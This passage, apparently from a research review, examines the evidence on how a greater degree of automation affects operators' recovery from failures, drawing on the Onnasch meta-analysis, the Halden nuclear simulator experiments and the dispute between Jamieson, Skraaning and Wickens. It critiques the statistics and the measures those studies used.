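The software's wrong diagnosis caused a larger problem, but one that did not depend on the degree of automation. Of the 42 students with software, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, whereas 13 of the 14 students working manually diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 had opened every display they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, but had not taken in the evidence. Limiting the software to diagnosis would not have prevented this error, because the diagnosis itself misled them.

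### The meta-analysis of 18 experiments

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments from 1990 onwards in a meta-analysis. Each experiment had to compare at least two degrees of automation that they could rank, and to measure at least one relevant outcome. Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by outcome, giving the same rank to conditions whose results did not differ to a statistically significant degree.

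They then calculated Kendall's rank correlation, τ (tau), which measures how closely two rankings agree. It runs from −1, when the rankings are exactly opposite, to +1, when they are the same. The calculation compares every pair of conditions:

τ = (C − D) / √(N × U)

C is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition has the higher outcome, and D is the number in which it has the lower outcome. N is the total number of pairs, and U is the number that do not tie on the outcome.

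Suppose an experiment has low, medium and high levels, which make three pairs. Low and medium tie, and high does better than both. Then C = 2, D = 0, N = 3 and U = 2, so τ = 2 / √6 = 0.816. If high does worse than both, τ is −0.816, the value the meta-analysis reports for the return to manual work in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues.

This method loses a lot of information. A significant difference of one second counts as much as a difference of one minute, and a small experiment that misses a real effect counts as a tie. An experiment with only two levels can score only −1, 0 or +1.

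Onnasch and colleagues averaged the values for each outcome and tested whether the average differed from zero in the predicted direction.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ | Results in individual experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 12 better with more automation, 3 no effect, 1 worse |
| Routine performance on secondary tasks | 8 | +0.29 | 3 better, 5 no effect |
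| Workload | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 no effect, 2 higher |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 lower, 4 no effect, 2 higher |
| Performance after failure | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 3 little or no effect, 1 better |

All four effects were in the predicted direction, but only the improvement in routine performance has strong support (p < 0.001). The effect on performance after failure was significant (p = 0.03), and the effect on situation awareness was barely significant (p = 0.049). Both tests were one-sided, meaning they counted only effects in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would double these two p values to about 0.06 and 0.10. For workload, the published p value of 0.056 appears to be a mistake, because the published t statistic of −1.28 for 12 experiments gives about 0.11. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that the results "fairly conclusively" confirmed the trade-off, but that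 wording is too strong for anything except routine performance.

They also placed the start of the harmful effects at the boundary between automation that analyses information and automation that selects an action. When a steam generator tube bursts, for example, this boundary lies between software that identifies the leaking steam generator and software that chooses which valves to close. In the six experiments that crossed the boundary, the average correlation with performance after failure was −0.90, compared with −0.34 across all the experiments.

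However, only two of the six have a result for performance after failure, and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin. One is the experiment described above, in which software that selected actions caused no more difficulty than software that only diagnosed faults. The difficulty increased when the software also carried out the actions. A boundary between selecting actions and carrying them out is plausible, since choosing an action forces people to think about the state of the system, but this is thin evidence for where the boundary lies.

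Fourteen of the 18 experiments tested students. Another tested Air Force personnel who were new to the task, so only three tested experts. Of those three, apparently only Metzger and Parasuraman's 2005 experiment with air traffic controllers measured performance after the automation failed, and it showed no effect of the degree of automation on any outcome. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but they had too few experiments with experts to tell.

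In 2020, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues acknowledged that the lack of real operators in complex settings was an obvious drawback. Their paper, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, responded to researchers who had challenged the trade-off with data from nuclear crews at Halden.

### Later tests

Wickens describes an experiment, published in 2014, in which participants controlled a simulated NASA robot arm. They steered it by hand, by hand with a line on the screen showing the path to follow, or with an autopilot that followed the line. The automation was correct in the first six trials. In the seventh, wrong coordinates led the path into a table, and the proximity warning also failed. Performance with the autopilot was the best before the failure and the worst after it. The line alone improved routine performance and did very little harm when it was wrong.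 These results support the trade-off between routine performance and recovery from failure, and also the idea that helping people understand a situation is safer than acting for them.

The largest recent test had a similar result. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students prevent conflicts between aircraft in a simulated air traffic control task. For half of the students, automation highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the students judged whether the aircraft would come too close. For the other half, automation resolved conflicts by itself. The automation missed six of 30 conflicts in both groups, and students with the lower degree of automation resolved the missed conflicts faster.

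People with more experience can also have trouble the first time automation fails. In work by Fitri Trapsilawati and colleagues, which Wickens summarises, 48 people with air traffic control experience used software that recommended how to resolve conflicts between aircraft. Their performance dropped when the software first gave bad advice that would have sent one aircraft towards another. The drop was much smaller among those who also had a side view of the aircraft's altitudes. But as Wickens notes, this work did not test how people cope when a lower degree of automation fails, so it can't show whether more automation made the drop larger.

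Newer meta-analyses address related questions. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combined 87 studies, found that people with better situation awareness tend to perform moderately better. This supports one link in the causal account, but a correlation can't show that losing awareness makes recovery worse. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings on workload, with some studies reporting similar levels in partially automated and manual driving.

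### Two remedies and what they assume

One remedy is to fix automation at an intermediate level, so that operators always keep part of the task. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) discusses intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved. According to *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*, Kaber and Endsley found that performance was best at low to intermediate levels, while higher levels made people less able to recover from failures. In one of the best arrangements, people and automation shared the monitoring and planning, and a person made the final decision. O'Hara and Higgins write that experienced pilots prefer automation that acts only with their consent.

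This remedy assumes that some level of automation gives most of the benefit with little of the harm. Onnasch and colleagues doubted that such a level exists, because each increase in automation seemed to bring some additional risk. But Kendall's τ is badly suited to finding a best level in the middle. If recovery is best at the medium level and equally poor at the low and high levels, the improvement from low to medium and the decline from medium to high cancel out, so τ is zero. The meta-analysis would then show no effect even though the choice of level mattered a great deal. Onnasch and colleagues still recommended keeping operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery is a serious concern.

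A fixed intermediate level of automation also gives operators less help in every busy period, even though automation will work in nearly all of them. Adaptive allocation is meant to avoid this by using a high degree of automation only when the crew needs it. It assumes that operators lose awareness of the plant's state gradually and can regain it through periods of manual work. The main evidence for this is the 1996 experiment on detecting failures after a temporary return to manual monitoring. A short return may restore attention but is unlikely to restore a skill that has faded over years.

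It also assumes that automation will seldom fail while it is doing the most. If an adaptive system uses its highest degree of automation 10% of the time, and failures are equally likely at any moment, only one in ten will happen then. But a plant disturbance can both overload the crew, which triggers more automation, and create conditions that the automation's designers did not foresee. Failures would then cluster when operators are busiest and doing the least by hand. Griffiths and colleagues found that students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when their workload was above their own average, so an adaptive system might hand work to automation just when the crew is least able to take it back.

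A good trigger might detect such vulnerable periods and lower the degree of automation in time, but its designers would need to know which signs to use. Students in the 2025 experiment resolved more of the missed conflicts when their trust in automation was above their own average. In an earlier experiment from the same group, *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022), higher trust predicted worse recovery, except among people whose trust was generally low. A system that returned work to operators whenever their trust rose would have fit the 2022 result for most trust levels, but in the 2025 experiment it would have stepped in when students were recovering better.

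Leaving the decision to operators can also be a problem, because they may not know they are out of the loop. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, reports that people using automated driving in a simulator recognised hazards more slowly than active drivers, yet overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond. An operator with the same false confidence would see no reason to ask for manual work.

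*Teaming with Technology*, Johnson's meta-analysis of studies from 2000 to 2025, found that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance and safety. Its safety category includes managing failures, but a combined average can't show whether people recovered better when the adaptive automation itself failed.

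## Halden experiments on malfunctions and cooperation between crew and automation

Most laboratory experiments on recovery from automation failures have tested students working alone. Researchers at Halden tested professional operators on full-scope simulators and made the automation malfunction. Studies in 1997, 2000, 2001 and 2004 dealt with trust in automation, the feedback it gives operators, and teamwork in future plants. The project issued its detailed results to member organisations as numbered work reports, and only summaries of some of these are public.

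### How a HAMMLAB experiment works

To prepare an experiment, researchers first write scenarios with process experts, who know from experience how a plant behaves. One such expert, Nihlwing, who has described the laboratory's boiling-water simulator, spent fifteen years as an operator and shift supervisor at the Swedish plant Oskarshamn 3. According to Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, two process experts and a nuclear engineer developed six scenarios for an experiment in 1998. A scenario sets the initial state of the plant and the time of each malfunction, and the experts work out beforehand what a good crew should do.

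NEI Magazine reported in the early 2000s that the control room had two operator stations, a supervisor station and a large overview display. Experimenters recorded sound, video, eye movements and the state of the plant, while an expert commented on the crew's work as it happened.

The simulated plant varied between experiments. Just before the first of these studies, the NRC (1996) described a laboratory with one full-scope simulator, of a pressurized-water reactor. By 2002 the laboratory had three: NORS, modelled on the Loviisa plant in Finland; HAMBO, modelled on Forsmark 3 in Sweden; and FRESH, which simulated a Westinghouse-type pressurized-water plant. Operators whose own plant differs from the simulated one have to learn unfamiliar equipment and displays, so some of their errors may have nothing to do with the automation.

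Experiments of this kind usually involve few crews, because licensed operators are scarce and each session takes a lot of preparation and analysis. Researchers have each crew work in every condition to get more data from it and to keep differences in skill between crews from distorting the comparison. *Communicating the meaning of process state information*, a Halden collaboration, compared three interfaces using six crews and six scenarios.

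A crew will recognise a fault it has already faced, so researchers who want to compare two interfaces need at least two scenarios. Half of the crews can handle fault A with the first interface and fault B with the second, while the other half do the reverse. The faults will differ in difficulty, which adds variation that can hide a real difference between the interfaces.

With six crews, even a consistent result is only just convincing. If two interfaces were equally good, all six crews would do better with the same one about 3% of the time by chance, and at least five of the six would do so about 22% of the time. In a test that only counts which interface each crew did better with, a single crew that goes against the trend can therefore make a statistically significant result inconclusive. Tests that use the size of the differences are usually more sensitive, but a Halden experiment that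 finds no effect is still weak evidence that none exists.

### What the researchers measure

The main performance measure is OPAS, the Operator Performance Assessment System. For each scenario, process experts list what the crew should detect and do, assign more points to the more important items, and then score the crew against the list. The table gives an example from an invented scenario in which automation stops partway through isolating a steam generator with a burst tube.

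| What the crew should do | Points | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect radioactivity on the steam side | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Identify the damaged steam generator | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Notice that automation has stopped | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Close the drain line by hand | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Send auxiliary feedwater to the other steam generators | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Score** | **12** | **7 (58%)** | **10 (83%)** |

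Crews earn points for good work that doesn't show in the final state of the plant, and the list of missed items shows where a crew went wrong. But the score depends on which items the experts choose and how many points they give each one. If they had given auxiliary feedwater eight points and left the other points unchanged, crew A would have scored 72% and crew B 56%. A crew that finds a good solution the experts didn't think of may also lose points, which is a problem in an experiment about improvisation.

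Researchers typically test situation awareness by pausing the simulator, hiding the displays and asking operators whether, for instance, the pressure in a tank has recently risen, fallen or stayed the same. They then compare the answers with the simulator's log. The answers can be scored objectively, but an operator may reasonably not know a value that a glance at the displays would have shown, and the questions can prompt the crew to look at things it had been ignoring. Operators usually report their workload on rating scales for mental demand, time pressure and effort.

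Halden researchers also ask operators to rate how well they cooperated with the automation. Operators might rate, for example, how easy it was to tell what the automation was doing. Skjerve and Skraaning (2004) studied this cooperation in its own right in *The quality of human-automation cooperation in human-system interface for nuclear power plants*. Other Halden experiments include the rating alongside task performance and workload.

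Joe (2014) argues that the idea of automation as a teammate relies considerably on simplifications and popular notions of what teamwork requires. This objection also applies to the cooperation ratings. An automatic system can't notice that an operator is confused and slow down, as a colleague might, so a high cooperation score may only mean that the system's displays are clear. That is useful to know, but the score shouldn't replace a measure of whether the crew dealt with the fault, because people can be pleased with automation that has misled them.

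### Human-centred automation as Halden defined it

The experiments of 2000 and 2001 belonged to Halden's Human-Centred Automation programme. The programme used "human-centred" to describe automation that supports operators in the role it leaves them, rather than in the usual sense that people keep final authority. According to NEI Magazine, this requires that operators' tasks not exceed what people can be expected to handle, and that operators have enough information, controls and time to act efficiently.

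The two meanings can conflict. If automation is about to isolate a steam generator and gives the crew five seconds to veto the action, the crew has final authority but too little time to check which steam generator is leaking, so the arrangement fails Halden's second condition. Operators have little authority over a reactor protection system, but it may satisfy both conditions because it leaves them with tasks they can manage. The Halden definition seems more useful to a designer, because authority does little for an operator who lacks the time or information to exercise it.

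It is hard to know what people "can be expected to handle", because a set of tasks may be manageable for months and become unmanageable in the minute after a controller fails. Designers who test only with working automation will approve allocations that fail when the automation fails. The programme therefore had good reason to concentrate on malfunctions. Halden researchers were also developing a functional modelling tool called FAME (Function Allocation Method), which they planned to evaluate using scenarios from the experiments.

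Neither condition requires the allocation to be static or adaptive. An adaptive system could help meet the first by taking over tasks when operators have too many, but it makes the second harder to meet because operators need different information and controls in each configuration.

### Trust and errors in 1997

Jamieson and Skraaning's chronology of Halden automation research begins with a 1997 HAMMLAB study called Trust in Automation. Operators who trust automation too much become complacent, while those who trust it too little waste effort redoing its work. But because the air traffic control results on trust and recovery conflict, a trust rating alone would not show whether a crew was ready for a failure.

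A public summary of the work report *Error detection and recovery* describes a HAMMLAB experiment from the same year, but doesn't identify the experiment as the trust study. Twelve operators from the Halden research reactor worked through six challenging scenarios on a simulated pressurized-water reactor. For two of the scenarios, the researchers used auto-confrontation, in which participants review and comment on their own performance. The participants reported what they believed were errors, and the researchers used these reports to test hypotheses statistically and to look for the mechanisms people use to manage their mistakes.

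According to the summary, the data were poor. A more basic limitation is that operators can report only the errors they recognise. If a crew wrongly believed throughout that automation was holding a level steady, the operators might not mention the level, but an expert scoring their performance would notice the missed failure. The participants also came from a small boiling-water research reactor, while the simulated plant was far larger and of another type.

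### Showing what the automation is doing

The next two experiments tested whether operators deal better with malfunctions when the interface shows the automation's activity directly. Skjerve, Strand and Saarni (2002), in *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs*, describe two closely related experiments, evidently those of 2000 and 2001. Licensed operators on a full-scale simulator faced two types of automation malfunction, using two interfaces. One gave explicit information about the automation through graphics and verbal messages. The other gave only implicit information, so operators had to infer what the automation was doing.

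The interfaces might differ, for example, when a small leak lets water escape from a tank whose level a controller keeps constant. The controller compensates by opening the supply valve further, so the level looks normal. With implicit information, an operator has to notice that the supply flow is unusually high and work out why. An explicit display could show that the controller is close to the limit of what it can do, and a voice message could announce this to everyone in the room.

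The researchers judged the result by the effectiveness of the "joint system", meaning the crew and the automation together. This is sensible for safety, because the reactor is cooled equally well whether an operator or the automation opens the valve. But when automation performs most of the tasks, its contribution can hide a real difference in how well the operators coped.

In the first experiment, the choice of interface had no clear effect on joint performance, but the researchers identified specific changes that the interface needed. In the second, the interface had a clear effect, and Skjerve, Strand and Saarni used both sets of results to recommend how designers should present explicit feedback.

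The most obvious explanation is that the first interface was flawed and the changes fixed it. If so, adding information about automation is not enough, and designers need to test the displays with operators and revise them. The researchers may also have missed a real but moderate effect in the first experiment because the sample was small. Another possibility is that they learned from the first experiment which cues operators needed for the malfunctions it used, and improved the interface specifically for those malfunctions. The benefit might then be smaller with an unfamiliar malfunction. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by testing crews on both interfaces with new malfunctions.

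The comparison also can't show how much the voice contributed, because the explicit interface combined it with graphics. Speech reaches operators who are looking elsewhere, and the whole crew hears it at once. But it disappears after a few seconds, and it competes with alarms and the crew's conversation when both are most frequent. O’Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*, recommend grading automation's messages by importance so that they don't intrude too much. The 2025 trial with US Army aviators also showed that more feedback isn't always better.

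The type of malfunction probably matters as much as the amount of feedback. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) separates elementary failures from systemic ones. In an elementary failure, the automation's own output is missing or wrong, for instance because of a programming error or a loss of power. In a systemic failure, the problem comes from how the automation interacts with the rest of the plant. A faulty sensor may give it false readings, two automatic systems may work against each other, or the automation may operate outside the conditions it was designed for.

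An explicit display should help most directly with elementary failures, because it can show that a controller has stopped or is behaving abnormally. If a sensor reading is false, the same display might show the controller holding the level at its target, and so make the crew more confident in a mistaken understanding of the plant. O'Hara and colleagues therefore recommend displays that help operators work out whether the fault is in the automation or in the systems connected to it.

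These experiments are also relevant to adaptive allocation, because a malfunction forces an unplanned shift of work from the automation to the crew. If operators need explicit feedback to handle that shift, they will probably also need it when a trigger shifts work from the crew to the automation.

### Extended teamwork

The 2004 study, which continued into 2005, was part of a programme on new ways of operating advanced reactors. Earlier work had examined cooperation between a crew and its automation, and this study extended that interest to how the crew itself was organised. Halden researchers issued a study plan and preliminary results to members in 2005 and a report on the study's lessons in 2008. They called the study exploratory. Such a study can show which arrangements cause trouble and suggest hypotheses, but a later controlled experiment is needed to establish that one arrangement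 is better than another.

Jamieson and Skraaning report a related Halden result, without naming the experiment, on how a handheld device affected crew members' understanding of the process. The effect differed significantly between the reactor operator, the turbine operator, the shift supervisor and the field operator, who works out in the plant (F(3, 32) = 9.26, effect size 0.46). An average for the whole crew would have concealed this difference. Crew averages could also conceal differences in studies of automation, where a display might keep the reactor operator well informed but do nothing for the supervisor.

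### Judging automation by recovery from unforeseen events

Skjerve, Skraaning, Saarni and Strand reviewed four Halden studies on highly automated systems in a chapter of *Simulator-based Human Factors Studies Across 25 Years* (2011), edited by Skjerve and Bye. They concluded that evaluations of how people and automation work together should prioritize the operators' ability to recover from unforeseen events. They reasoned that operating procedures alone can't guide a crew through such an event, so operators depend heavily on the information the interface displays.

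The reasoning about procedures is largely right, because procedure writers can't give the steps for a situation they didn't imagine. However, the emergency procedures that the industry adopted after Three Mile Island start from the plant's symptoms instead of a diagnosis, so they cover many events that nobody foresaw in detail. A crew can restore cooling, for example, without knowing why it was lost. But these procedures deal with the state of the plant, so they are much less likely to help operators work out why an automatic system keeps closing a valve they have just opened, or which of its steps the system has left unfinished.

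Later Halden work gives some support. *Experiments performed in Halden simulators, the link between technology and crew roles* (Bye, 2020) reports that procedures fit atypical situations poorly. In complex scenarios, crews that thought well together diagnosed the problem sooner. The correlation between team cognition and diagnosis time was −0.60, so team cognition accounted for about a third of the variation (0.60² = 0.36). In the basic versions of the scenarios, the correlation was 0.01, so tests using only those versions would have missed the effect. The comparison is between crews rather than automation designs, but easy tests could miss a design's weaknesses in the same way.

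Designers who give priority to recovery can still make a bad choice if they ignore how often each kind of event occurs. As an invented example, suppose crews face a million demands, 1,000 of them unforeseen. With design A, crews mishandle one in 1,000 routine demands and one in five unforeseen ones. With design B, they mishandle two in 1,000 routine demands but one in ten unforeseen ones.

| | Routine demands mishandled | Unforeseen demands mishandled |
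|---|---|---|
| Design A | 999 | 200 |
| Design B | 1,998 | 100 |

Design B prevents 100 failures of recovery but causes 999 more routine errors, so it is the better choice only if a failed recovery is at least ten times as harmful as a routine error. That will often be true in a nuclear plant, because protection systems and colleagues catch most routine errors. It won't be true of every function, so giving recovery "priority" should mean testing it thoroughly, not accepting any number of extra routine errors to improve it.

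Testing crews on unforeseen events is also difficult because the experimenters have to write the scenarios, so an event can be unforeseen by the crew but not by the experimenters. *Communicating the meaning of process state information* handled this by using some scenarios within the plant's design and others outside it. *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) likewise evaluated an interface with licensed operators on a full-scope simulator. Skraaning's list of systemic failures could help test designers choose a wider range of events than they would think of themselves. Even with these measures, operators in a laboratory expect something to break, while operators on an ordinary night shift usually don't, so HAMMLAB results probably overstate how quickly crews notice a failure.

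Skjerve and her fellow reviewers also concluded that explicit information about automation's activity, including verbal feedback, helps operators work efficiently with it. The second experiment on human-centred automation supports the value of explicit information in general, but it doesn't show that speech adds a separate benefit. The reviewers further concluded that even automation with good feedback can't replace a human colleague in the same room when the crew has to recover from a failure.

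The claim that automation can't replace a colleague in the control room is plausible. A colleague can question a diagnosis, take over an unrelated task, or notice that someone is watching the wrong screen. But the claim combines two comparisons, one between a person and automation and the other between a colleague in the room and one elsewhere. A full test would need crews with a colleague present, crews with a colleague on a voice or video link, and crews with automation in the colleague's place. The word "can't" is also too strong, because the evidence comes from the automatic systems of that period. The lesson does support caution about using automation to justify a smaller crew, particularly if the case for the reduction is based on normal operation.

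Halden's current experiments on automation failure can't settle this question, because they test operators one at a time. Skraaning describes a compact laboratory with a single-unit simulator of a small modular reactor, where researchers study systemic failures and look for ways to help operators handle them. Single operators are much easier to recruit than whole crews, so the researchers can test more failures. But if having a colleague present matters as much as the 2011 review concluded, these operators will recover less well than a crew would. A display that helps a lone operator may also add little in a crew, where a second person would have spotted the problem anyway.

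## Halden tests of the trade-off and the dispute over them

Experiments on realistic plant simulators have given the routine-failure trade-off little support. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed four studies that Halden researchers ran between 1998 and 2009. They found no evidence that operators with more automation performed worse after a failure, and warned that models based on levels of automation could lead designers to build unsafe systems. Wickens and three colleagues, two of whom had worked with him on the meta-analysis that supports the trade-off, replied that the most important of these experiments had not tested it properly.

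The dispute matters for adaptive allocation because handing work back to operators to keep them in the loop makes sense only if a high degree of automation takes them out of the loop.

### Sorting scenarios by level of automation

The 1998 experiment used the NORS simulator and had some funding from IPSN, a French nuclear safety institute. The researchers assumed that in a real plant the level of automation is tied to the work the crew is doing, and that separating the two would produce artificial results. The experts who wrote the six scenarios therefore classified them by level of automation, rather than having crews do the same task with more or less automation.

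The scenarios were realistic, but crews with high automation did different work from crews with low automation. If the high-automation crews did worse, the cause might have been a harder fault rather than the automation. Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed the data and got ambiguous results.

They then tried to check the experts' classification against technical data. For each scenario, they looked at how many controllers, interlocks, limitation systems, protection systems and automatic sequences were involved, and for how long. They did the same for manual work that replaced automation. From these figures they calculated many indexes of the level of automation. None matched the experts' classification, and by choosing a suitable index they could justify almost any classification.

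An invented example shows how this can happen. The minutes are totals for all the devices or operators involved.

| | Scenario P | Scenario Q | Scenario R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic actions | 40 | 25 | 20 |
| Manual actions | 25 | 15 | 2 |
| Minutes of automatic activity | 30 | 120 | 60 |
| Minutes of manual work | 10 | 80 | 5 |

Scenario P is the most automated if the index counts automatic actions, and Q is if it counts minutes of automatic activity. If the index subtracts manual work, R is highest on both measures. The choice between actions and minutes makes a large difference because an interlock acts in an instant while a controller may run for hours.

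Jamieson and Skraaning asked whether the level of automation might be an abstraction with no basis in real work. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a single level for a whole scenario is arbitrary, because a scenario contains many tasks, each with its own level. The comparison can still be clear for one task. For example, software that closes the valves of a damaged steam generator does more of the isolation than software that only displays the steps. The trade-off is a prediction about this kind of comparison, so the 1998 study is not evidence for or against it. The study is more of a problem for designers who want to assign a single level to a whole control room or to one configuration of an adaptive system.

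### Looking for operators who had fallen out of the loop

Crews in a 2009 HAMMLAB experiment worked with far more automation than they were used to. On the simulated Swedish boiling-water plant, automation took the reactor from a cold start to 50% power and did basic process monitoring, and the operators stepped in when something failed. The experiment was mainly about other questions, including displays and the staffing of several units, but Jamieson and Skraaning used its data to look for out-of-the-loop events, which they expected such a high level of automation to produce.

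The researchers filtered the data in stages, from all the performance data to possible out-of-the-loop events, then probable events and finally true ones. They searched for outliers, such as unusually low situation awareness or task performance. A process expert also watched each crew live and pressed a button when it seemed to fall out of the loop and again when it recovered. Video recordings, simulator logs and operator interviews provided further evidence. Experts then reviewed the possible events and judged 17 probable, compared with 127 cases in which the operators had stayed in the loop.

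The experts finally analysed the 17 probable events in detail. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded from the study that the expected performance losses did not occur, so the experts evidently found other explanations for these events. For example, a crew may respond slowly because it is dealing with a more urgent alarm.

The review was a sensible precaution, but it could only remove events. If each of three stages kept 80% of the real ones, only about half would remain (0.8³ = 0.51). A search for outliers would also miss a small loss that affected every crew, such as a 20-second delay caused by high automation. To detect that, the researchers would have needed a comparison group with less automation, which this analysis did not have. The study suggests that crews can work with very high automation without frequent, obvious lapses, but it can't show whether they would have done better with less.

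### Two experiments with computerized procedures

The other two studies were controlled experiments. Both used a computerized procedure system, which let the researchers vary the degree of automation without changing the task.

One Halden test used Électricité de France's FITNESS simulator. More automation made routine work faster (F(2, 10) = 6.80, p = 0.014), but it had no significant effect on performance after a failure, situation awareness or workload. The results therefore supported the expected benefit of automation but not the expected costs.

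That is weak evidence against the costs, because the degrees of freedom, (6 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 10, imply only six participants, each working with three degrees of automation. A moderate loss in recovery probably would not show up in a sample that small, though a very large improvement in routine speed could. Jamieson and Skraaning also note that the participants worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. Anyone who ignored it would have worked with less automation than the experiment assumed.

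Their slides date the experiment to 2001 in one place and 2002 in another. They also describe the participants as mostly engineers when explaining the missing effects, but as licensed operators in a table that uses the experiment as evidence from a realistic setting. If most were engineers, the experiment provides little evidence about licensed crews.

The dispute is mainly about the other experiment, run in HAMMLAB in 2002. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019) reported it as a test of the trade-off, although its designers had not planned it as one. Eight crews of licensed operators each worked with four degrees of procedure automation, from manual upwards.

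The scenarios had three phases. In the first, which took about half an hour, the crew tested the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves, which operate the larger relief valves. One relief valve stuck open. The procedure system could not proceed to the next step, and the crew was supposed to stop the flow with a separate block valve. In the second phase, a disturbance such as a steam leak made the relief system open again, and the crew had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a loss of coolant. In the third, an automatic reactor trip exposed the same fault again. The four versions of the scenario differed in which valve failed and what caused the disturbance.

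More automation did not significantly change response time, task performance or workload. Measured situation awareness rose, which is the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. But the operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty in carrying out the procedure and rated their cooperation with the automation lower.

The awareness measure was the Important Parameter Assessment Questionnaire (IPAQ). After each scenario, operators rated the importance of eight process parameters from 1 (unimportant) to 6 (very important). Process experts had already judged the same parameters. The researchers scored each rating only as agreeing or disagreeing with the experts, so an operator who agreed on six parameters would score 75%, and one who guessed would score 50% on average.

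### Checking the statistics

Jamieson and Skraaning give an effect size for each of the three significant results. The usual effect size for this design is partial eta squared, which is the variation due to the degree of automation as a share of that variation plus the error. It can be calculated from F and its two degrees of freedom:

effect size = (F × df₁) / (F × df₁ + df₂)

| Measure | Result | Published effect size | Effect size calculated from F |
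|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness (IPAQ) | F(3, 63) = 2.68 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Ratings of staying in the loop | F(3, 63) = 5.12 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Ratings of cooperation with automation | F(3, 63) = 14.69 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The two ratings match, but the awareness figure of 0.30 doesn't. According to a footnote in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), it comes from a linear contrast, a separate test of whether scores rise steadily from the lowest degree of automation to the highest. The slides show it beside the F value of the overall test, which checks only whether the four averages differ at all. A reader would wrongly conclude that automation had a larger effect on awareness than on the operators' feeling of being in the loop.

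A linear contrast is reasonable here because the trade-off predicts a steady trend. If the contrast used its own error term with 21 degrees of freedom, an effect size of 0.30 would correspond to F = 9.0 and p = 0.007, which agrees with the researchers' later statement that the linear effect had a p value of 0.01. The overall test is less convincing, since F(3, 63) = 2.68 gives a p value of about 0.054, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Whether the improvement in awareness is significant therefore depends on the test used.

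The 63 error degrees of freedom are also surprising, because eight crews each working in four conditions should give (8 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 21. A total of 63 would require 22 units, since (22 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 63. Eight crews of three make 24 operators, so the researchers probably analysed individual operators' answers, with data missing for two.

Members of the same crew face the same events and talk to each other, so their answers aren't independent. Treating them as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. With the same F values and 21 error degrees of freedom, p would be about 0.07 for awareness, about 0.008 for staying in the loop, and far below 0.001 for cooperation. This check is rough, because an analysis of crew averages would produce different F values, but it suggests that the operators' complaints about automation are better established than the improvement in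 their awareness.

Researchers normally measure response time and task performance for a whole crew, so they probably had only eight values per condition for each. If so, the experiment had the least data on recovery, where the lack of an effect matters most.

### The objections from Wickens and colleagues

Wickens and colleagues made five objections to the 2019 paper. The most fundamental is that the failure was in the plant, where a relief valve stuck open, while the automated procedure system worked as intended throughout. They argue that for a proper test, the procedure system should have become unavailable, suggested a wrong step or failed to report a critical condition. Software that helps a crew manage faults might well improve the crew's performance if it keeps working, so it would not be surprising that more of it did no harm.

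However, the stuck valve also stopped the automation, because the plant no longer met the conditions for the next step. The crew had to work out why and act by hand, the sort of takeover that worries designers. Jamieson and Skraaning later developed this argument in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), where they criticise definitions of automation failure that are too narrow or too broad. Even a critic who agreed with the other four objections accepted that the stuck valve was representative of many automation failures.

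The objection is therefore only partly right. The experiment was a fair test of what happens when automation can't continue, but not of what happens when it gives wrong information, which may be very different for a crew. Operators can see where to look when a sequence stops at a certain step, but they have a reason not to check an open valve if the automation reports it as closed. The crew had also already seen the stuck valve by the second and third phases, which makes the experiment a weaker test of surprise.

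Wickens and colleagues also point out that the experiment didn't measure routine performance, which the 2019 paper acknowledges, so it couldn't show whether a gain in routine work offset any loss in recovery. It could still test the separate predictions that recovery and situation awareness get worse.

A bigger problem is that Jamieson and Skraaning appear to have classified one result in two ways. Their 2018 table lists the absence of a performance effect under routine performance and leaves the column for performance after a failure blank. The 2019 paper lists what is evidently the same result under performance after a failure. Either description fits the scenario, because a periodic valve test is routine work and a stuck valve is a failure. But the result can't be evidence against both the prediction about routine performance and the one about performance after a failure.

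The objection to IPAQ as a measure of situation awareness is the strongest of the five. An operator can know that a relief valve's position is important and still believe that an open valve is closed. IPAQ would give full credit for that knowledge without detecting the mistake. Wickens and colleagues add that its scores partly reflect general knowledge of the plant, which an experienced operator has before the scenario begins. Its timing is also a weakness, because by the end of a scenario a crew may have worked out what it did not understand when the valve first stuck.

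Automation may even have raised IPAQ scores without improving awareness. A more automated procedure system may display more of the plant data relevant to each step, so operators could learn from the screen which parameters matter without following how they changed.

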